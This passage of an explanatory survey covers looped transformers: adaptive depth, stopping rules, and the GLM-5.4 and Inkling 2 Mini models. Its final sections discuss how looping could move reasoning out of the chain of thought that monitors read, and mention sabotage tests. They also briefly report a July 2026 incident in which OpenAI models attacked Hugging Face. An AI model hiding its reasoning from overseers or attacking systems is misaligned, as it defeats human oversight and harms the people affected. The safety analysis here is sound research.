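| Modular arithmetic (MANO) | Evaluates an expression and gives the remainder after division by 23 | Number of operators, 3 to 16 in training |
| Graph traversal (BREVO) | Lists everything that one node of a graph depends on, in a set order | Number of nodes, 3 to 30 in training |
| Textbook algorithms (CLRS-Text) | Gives the result of sorting, shortest paths and other algorithms | Input size |
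| Artificial grammar (LANO) | Generates strings that follow a set of grammar rules | Work that a parser does at each token |

The arithmetic expressions put each operator before its operands. For example, "× 5 + 7 20" means 5 × (7 + 20). The sum is 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, and 5 × 4 gives the answer, 20. Each additional operator adds one calculation.

On the first three tasks, the average depth of the answer tokens rose with difficulty, although the models never received a difficulty label. On arithmetic and graph traversal, the stepwise version reached the same accuracy with fewer loops. In both versions, depth rose while the model learned the task, often almost to the limit, then fell while accuracy stayed the same.

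The grammar task has no single measure of size, so Moosa and colleagues ran a parser on the strings the models generated. They computed the rank correlation between each token's expected depth and the parser's work at that token. A correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the tokens in the same order.

| Parser's work at the token | Early | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Partial interpretations still open (parse-space expansion) | 0.666 | 0.456 |
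| Phrases completed at the token (parse convergence) | −0.264 | −0.111 |
| Additions | 0.618 | 0.463 |
| Multiplications | 0.645 | 0.490 |

As expected, the model uses more loops where the string is ambiguous and fewer where the ambiguity resolves. But the number of open interpretations also tends to grow along a string, since a phrase could have started at any earlier token, so some of its correlation with depth could reflect position. Position is unlikely to explain all of it, because the count of completed phrases also covers every possible starting point, yet it correlates negatively with depth.

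### What each version responds to

Moosa and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the answer tokens of correctly solved graph problems to find out what determines the depth. The table shows the change in expected depth, in loops, when a feature increases by one and graph size stays the same.

| Feature | Early | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that depend on the current node | +0.134 | +0.168 |
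| How deep the search has gone | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes waiting in the search | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that have just become available | −0.079 | −0.286 |

The first feature describes the graph itself, and the other three describe how far the algorithm has got. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early version relies on structure and the stepwise version follows the algorithm. But the stepwise version responds slightly more to structure as well, so the difference is that it also follows the search. The early version depends heavily on graph size. Leaving size out of its regression lowers the explained share of variation by 28 percentage points, compared with 5 for the stepwise version.

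The early version can still adjust its depth to a calculation when the opening layer provides enough information about it. On arithmetic, it does much of its computation while reading the question. A formula fitted to its depths predicts about one loop for the first operator in "− × 3 4 + 5 6" and about five for the "+". At the "+", the model has just read the complete product 3 × 4, and the predicted depth rises further if the preceding part contains more operators. The extra loops probably evaluate that preceding part, so a token's depth can reflect computation left over from earlier tokens.

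Moosa and colleagues tuned the learning rate and penalty settings only for the early version and reused them for the stepwise one. The models were also tiny, with about 5 million parameters for arithmetic and 14 million for the other tasks.

### Simpler stopping rules on the same arithmetic

A model can use more depth on harder problems and still choose its depth poorly. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, using the same kind of arithmetic with up to ten operators and a four-layer block looped up to six times. Some of their models learned a stopping gate, which also set how much each loop's prediction counted in the training loss, as in PonderNet. Others had no gate and weighted each loop's prediction by a fixed amount that favoured early loops. After training, the ungated models stopped when the gap between the top two scores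 was large enough, much as CALM does. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach each accuracy, over three runs.

| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same depth for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Gap between top two scores | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Learned linear gate | The gate | 2.80 | not reached |
| Learned two-layer gate | The gate | 3.58 | not reached |

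The learned gates gave harder expressions more loops, but they did worse than stopping every input at the same depth. The main problem was the predictions available at each loop. Popescu and colleagues found that a new gate worked well when fitted to a frozen model that had been trained with fixed weights, but fitting a new gate to a model that had been trained with a gate did not help.

The number of operators ranks the expressions by difficulty, but the depth a model needs also depends on its training. An average of 1.55 loops is about six layers, fewer than the ten calculations in the longest expressions.

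Ouro's gate, which had its own second stage of training, did better against simple rules. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Most of the accuracy differences were under one percentage point.

On arithmetic, stopping after an average of 1.26 loops instead of 6 made the model only 1.36 times as fast, because the small repeated block accounts for only part of the running time.

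### More loops on unfamiliar sizes, but wrong answers

If ANIRA had learned a general algorithm, it would work on input sizes it wasn't trained on. On the textbook algorithms, depth kept following input size, but accuracy dropped sharply at unseen sizes, even those between sizes in the training data. The six-loop limit can't explain the failures at these in-between sizes, since the models solved larger inputs with the same limit. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate solutions for particular sizes.

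Varying the depth does not seem to cause this failure. Accuracy on arithmetic with more than 16 operators also fell sharply in a looped model with fixed depth and in an ordinary transformer. The stepwise version was somewhat more accurate on the longest expressions, but its accuracy was still low.

A model can fail on a longer input because it stops at the wrong loop or because no loop produces the right answer. ANIRA's accuracy curves don't show which happened, so Kuo and colleagues ran an oracle test on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols, longer than any in training. They compared how often at least one loop gave the right answer with how often the model was right at the loop where it stopped.

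| Task | Loops in training | Right at some loop | Right where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% |
| Binary addition | Learned stopping | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| Listing each symbol once | Always 20 | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Listing each symbol once | Learned stopping | 82.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | Always 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Copying | Learned stopping | 43.2% | 41.3% |

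On addition with learned stopping, a perfect stopping rule would gain only about 6 points, because 55% of answers were wrong at every loop tested. On copying, learned stopping chose well among the available answers but left fewer correct ones to choose from. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this comparison for adaptive models and lists the behaviour of stopping rules on unfamiliar lengths as an open problem.

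Extra loops can also damage a correct answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analysed a simplified model that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. Each loop triples the number of steps that information has travelled, so large graphs need more loops. But training at a fixed depth leaves a small bias towards treating all nodes alike. After t loops, the part of the state that depends on the graph has the weight

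γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2)

where γ is usually slightly below 1. (This γ is unrelated to the one in ANIRA's loss.) If γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.88 after three loops, 0.30 after five and 0.03 after six. Eventually the model connects nodes that have no path between them. In one experiment, a model trained with three loops on paths of four nodes solved paths of 16 nodes exactly with six loops, but failed with too few or too many.

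Some models do generalize to unseen sizes. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped models to combine chains of facts, such as finding the spouse of a song's performer. Running more loops after training let the models handle longer chains than any they had trained on, although too many loops made the predictions worse. *PAR* (2026) reports a stronger result for models that learn when to stop looping. The models tracked the order of five items through a series of swaps, and were trained on at most 32 swaps. On sequences of 512 swaps, their accuracy was 92.9% with learned stopping and 93.2% when the number of loops was set to the number of swaps. Results varied considerably between the six runs.

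### School mathematics

Moosa and colleagues also tested ANIRA on ordinary language. They added both kinds of stopping decision to a Llama model that other researchers had converted to run eight loops, then trained each version on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. The test, GSM-Symbolic, generates grade-school problems from templates, and its harder versions add one or two clauses to each question.

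| Questions | Always 8 loops | Early | Mean loops | Stepwise | Mean loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.26% | 45.70% | 6.06 | 43.68% | 4.11 |
| One more clause | 23.54% | 24.06% | 6.00 | 23.02% | 4.11 |
| Two more clauses | 5.80% | 5.80% | 5.98 | 5.08% | 4.00 |

The questions became much harder, but depth fell slightly. The stepwise version used about half the loops and lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy. The comparison doesn't include models fixed at four or six loops, so most of this saving might have been possible without choosing a depth for each token.

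Flat depth is weaker evidence against adaptive computation than it looks. The means cover only answer tokens, but in the arithmetic task the early version did much of its computation while reading the question. If a model writes out its working, an extra clause may also lengthen the answer, which increases total computation even at the same depth per token. On the hardest questions, always running eight loops was no more accurate than the early version's average of six, so more loops may not have helped. If difficulty means the loss that more computation removes, giving those questions more loops could have been wasteful.

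Other models do use more loops on harder questions. In *RecurTrace* (2026), a model with learned stopping averaged 3.10 loops on hard maths questions from MathQA and 2.50 on easy ones. It had a separate stopping unit for each task, which may make the differences easier to learn. *AdaLoop* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models that answer questions about images. These models stopped when the answer became stable and were given no difficulty labels. Stopping this way was also more accurate than stopping after the first loop for most levels of difficulty.

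Some ordinary transformers also seem to use more of their layers on harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining 2 to 10 relationships. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for easier questions than for harder ones. Most smaller models did not show this pattern. It was clearest in models fine-tuned on the stories without any attempt to preserve their general language ability. The earlier studies that found little difference between easy and hard tasks averaged over every token in the answer, while Curth and colleagues looked at a single token, where a difference is easier to see.

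## GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini: looped models in commercial use

Two companies released looped language models in November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle layers three times for every token. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced three days later, runs its middle layers twice. Neither model is adaptive, since each uses the same number of layer passes for a comma as for the hardest step of a calculation. LongCat-Flash, a model nearly as large as GLM-5.4, does vary its computation from token to token.

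| | Inkling 2 Mini | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.4 billion | About 750 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 78 |
| Layers that repeat | 12, three times | 28, twice |
| Layer passes per token | 48 | 106 |
| Increase over running each layer once | 100% | 36% |

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives the layout of Inkling 2 Mini. For GLM-5.4, Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, reports that the first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once:

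26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106

GLM-5, the model on which GLM-5.4 is based, uses about 40 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis. If all layers need about the same computation, the loop raises the computation per token to the equivalent of 54 billion parameters.

Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting every repeat, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Counting the repeats raises the total by only 59%, although the number of layer passes doubles. This is presumably because each token uses the weights outside the layers, such as the output matrix, only once.

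### How Z.ai looped a trained model

Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary models with the same training budget. Z.ai therefore took the already trained GLM-5 base model and continued training it with the middle layers repeated.

At first, the output of the second pass replaced each token's vector. The vectors grew from pass to pass, and the layers above received inputs unlike any in their original training. Z.ai fixed this by adding a gate that sets how much of the update enters the vector for each token and each pass. After training, the gate let through all of the second pass's update but only part of the first's, with a larger part on harder tokens.

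Like other soft weighting, the gate controls how much of an update the model writes but does not change the amount of computation, because all 28 layers run regardless of the gate's value. The gate values also do not identify tokens that could skip the second pass, since that pass generally writes its whole update.

GLM-5.4 also limits the memory its loop uses. The second pass reads the keys and values cached by the first and stores its own only for the latest 128 tokens, which adds 3,584 cache entries (one per token in each repeated layer). Storing separate keys and values for every token in both passes would add 28 million entries to the usual 78 million for a text of one million tokens, the longest the model supports.

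The second pass also saves some attention computation. For each token, GLM-5 selects a subset of earlier tokens to attend to, and the second pass reuses the first pass's selection. Z.ai reports that selecting again would give nearly identical results.

GLM-5.4 generates up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load. Working out how much time the second pass adds would also require the speed of the same model without the loop.

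### The 30-billion-parameter comparison

Z.ai's controlled evidence comes from a smaller model with the same architecture. The looped and unlooped versions had the same number of parameters, and both wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Test | Unlooped | Looped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
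| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

The largest gain is on competition maths, which fits Ouro's finding that loops help more with multi-step calculation than with storing facts. But AIME25 has only 30 questions, so a gain of 11 points means between three and four more correct answers.

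The looped version was also trained with about 10% more computation, and it uses more computation per token: 36% more if the same share of its layers repeats as in GLM-5.4. Its answers were 2% to 15% shorter, so each would still have taken roughly 16% to 33% more computation. The test therefore supports looping as a way to improve a model of fixed size. It didn't include an unlooped model with 36% more layers, so it doesn't establish that looping uses computation better than adding layers would.

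Z.ai ran the comparison itself. It says it also validated the loop at 1, 4 and 750 billion parameters, but it hasn't published those results. It claims that the full GLM-5.4 is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but gives no benchmark table. Its documentation reports that GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of comparisons with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, and lost 23.1%, but doesn't describe the tasks or the judging. Outside researchers can't yet examine the model directly, because Z.ai plans to release the weights only "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

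### Inkling 2 Mini against ordinary models

Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model of about the same total size, received the same score.

| Average per task | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |
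| Price | $0.59 | $3.53 |

Thinking Machines Lab says that looping helps the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, yet Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score. It still used about 2.8 times less computation, by a measure that multiplies active parameters by tokens. (The output tokens alone would give a factor of 3.6, so the measure presumably counts other tokens as well.)

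That saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Qwen3.8 27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas Inkling 2 Mini would use only 3.4 billion if each layer ran once. Looping raises that number, so it could only help by improving the score, and a comparison between two different models can't isolate that effect.

Looping also makes each token slower to generate. Thinking Machines Lab estimates decoding speed for one sequence by assuming that the chip reads 614 gigabytes of weights per second, at two bytes per weight, and rereads the looped layers on every pass. Each token then requires reading 5.4 billion weights, which limits speed to 57 tokens per second. If each layer were read only once, the total would be 3.4 billion weights and the limit would be 90. Qwen3.8 27B has a limit of about 11 on the same assumptions. Most of the released Inkling weights take up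 four bits each, which allows higher speeds and lets the whole model fit in about 20 gigabytes, small enough for some laptops.

Its price is also low only relative to some models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, available only as a service, scored 28 on the same index at $0.15 per task.

### Why the number of loops is fixed

Both companies justify looping by the amount of computation it gives each token, and neither argument requires that amount to vary. Z.ai says that large software projects and long chains of reasoning need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab found that extra loops improved scores on long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge. It measured this on a second model that can run with different numbers of loops. The company released that model for research because it allows cleaner comparisons between depths, while the main product always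 uses three loops.

Deng et al. and the Ouro team found that variable loops also complicate training and text generation. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (an online essay from September 2026) quotes another objection, that dynamic looping is unreliable because it usually means giving up a separate cache for each loop.

GLM-5.4 drops most of its second-pass cache, which could make variable loop counts easier to add. Later tokens mainly read first-pass entries, which every token has, so a token that skipped the second pass would leave a gap only in the 128-token window. Maier reports that Z.ai's next step is adaptive loop counts, with more passes for harder tokens.

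However, skipping the second pass saves little computation when there are at most two. The second pass makes up 28 of the 106 layer passes, so skipping it for half of all tokens would cut the arithmetic by 13%. The time saved in a batch would probably be smaller, because the chip must read at least some of the repeated layers' weights again if even one sequence needs the second pass. Allowing a third or fourth pass for hard tokens would let the model vary the number of passes more, but would add computation.

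### Shorter written reasoning

Extra depth lets a model do more computation between one token and the next. In an ordinary transformer, results move up through the layers and return to the first layer only through a generated token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the strongest models can't solve a complex problem in one pass, so they write down intermediate steps and read them back.

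Developers monitor this written reasoning, the chain of thought, for signs that a model is doing something unauthorised. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) that the chain of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. If a model does some of its reasoning in loops instead, developers have less text to monitor.

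The looped 30-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai interprets this as the model doing more of its reasoning in depth and less in text. Maier finds that plausible but points out that the additional training could also be responsible. A more accurate model may also write less because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

The full GLM-5.4 has the opposite problem. Z.ai says it tends to fall into "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction that improve accuracy but add time and expense. In early outside coding tests at maximum effort, it took about four times as long as a competing model.

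Thinking Machines Lab has better evidence, because it varied the number of loops within a single trained model. With more loops, the chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible. The company also measured what the model could do without writing any reasoning, using a time horizon, which rates the difficulty of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one loop to 37 seconds with three. Hidden reasoning therefore increased, though a task that takes a person 37 seconds is still short. Results on sabotage tests did not trend upward with more loops. But legible text can still leave out steps, so these results don't prove that monitors see everything that matters.

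Loops may not pose a special danger, because ordinary layers add hidden steps too. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops. Inkling 2 Mini uses 48 layer passes, fewer than the 78 GLM-5 used before Z.ai looped it.

Repeated layers may add less hidden reasoning than new ones. The essay cites an estimate that increasing a model's layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles its time horizon without written reasoning. By that rule, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. If the research model has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, three loops doubled its depth but made its horizon only 2.3 times as long. The estimate is uncertain, according to the essay, so this comparison is rough.

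The stronger concern is that operators may be able to raise the number of loops easily later. They can't deepen a finished ordinary model without further work, but they can run a looped model for more loops. On a test of serial reasoning, the Thinking Machines research model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

Much of this debate started with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, shortly before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and would reveal less of its thinking. Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as responding that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

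In OpenAI's most specific statement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This limits the total number of steps but leaves the number of loops open, since ten loops through 8 layers are as deep as two loops through 40. It also gives no absolute depth, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model.

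Pachocki does not mention loops in his statement, but Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies that Astra has some looping. Pachocki also promised more details later.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers three or four loops from Pachocki's statement, but this number is a guess. The statement also doesn't specify whether the number is fixed or varies between tokens. Greenblatt pointed out that the statement is consistent with a model whose loop count OpenAI has set low for now and could easily raise.

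GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini both produce chains of thought, contrary to Kahn's claim that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Kahn also reports that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Repeating a layer saves storage but adds arithmetic, so a looped model can save that much computing power only if it replaces a larger model or generates far fewer tokens.

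Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. So far, larger models have not used more loops. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged about 32 loops in training. Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion, used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two, the same as GLM-5.4. The essay suggests that a small number of loops may currently be the most efficient use of computation, but cites no direct test in the largest models. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder even without changes in architecture.
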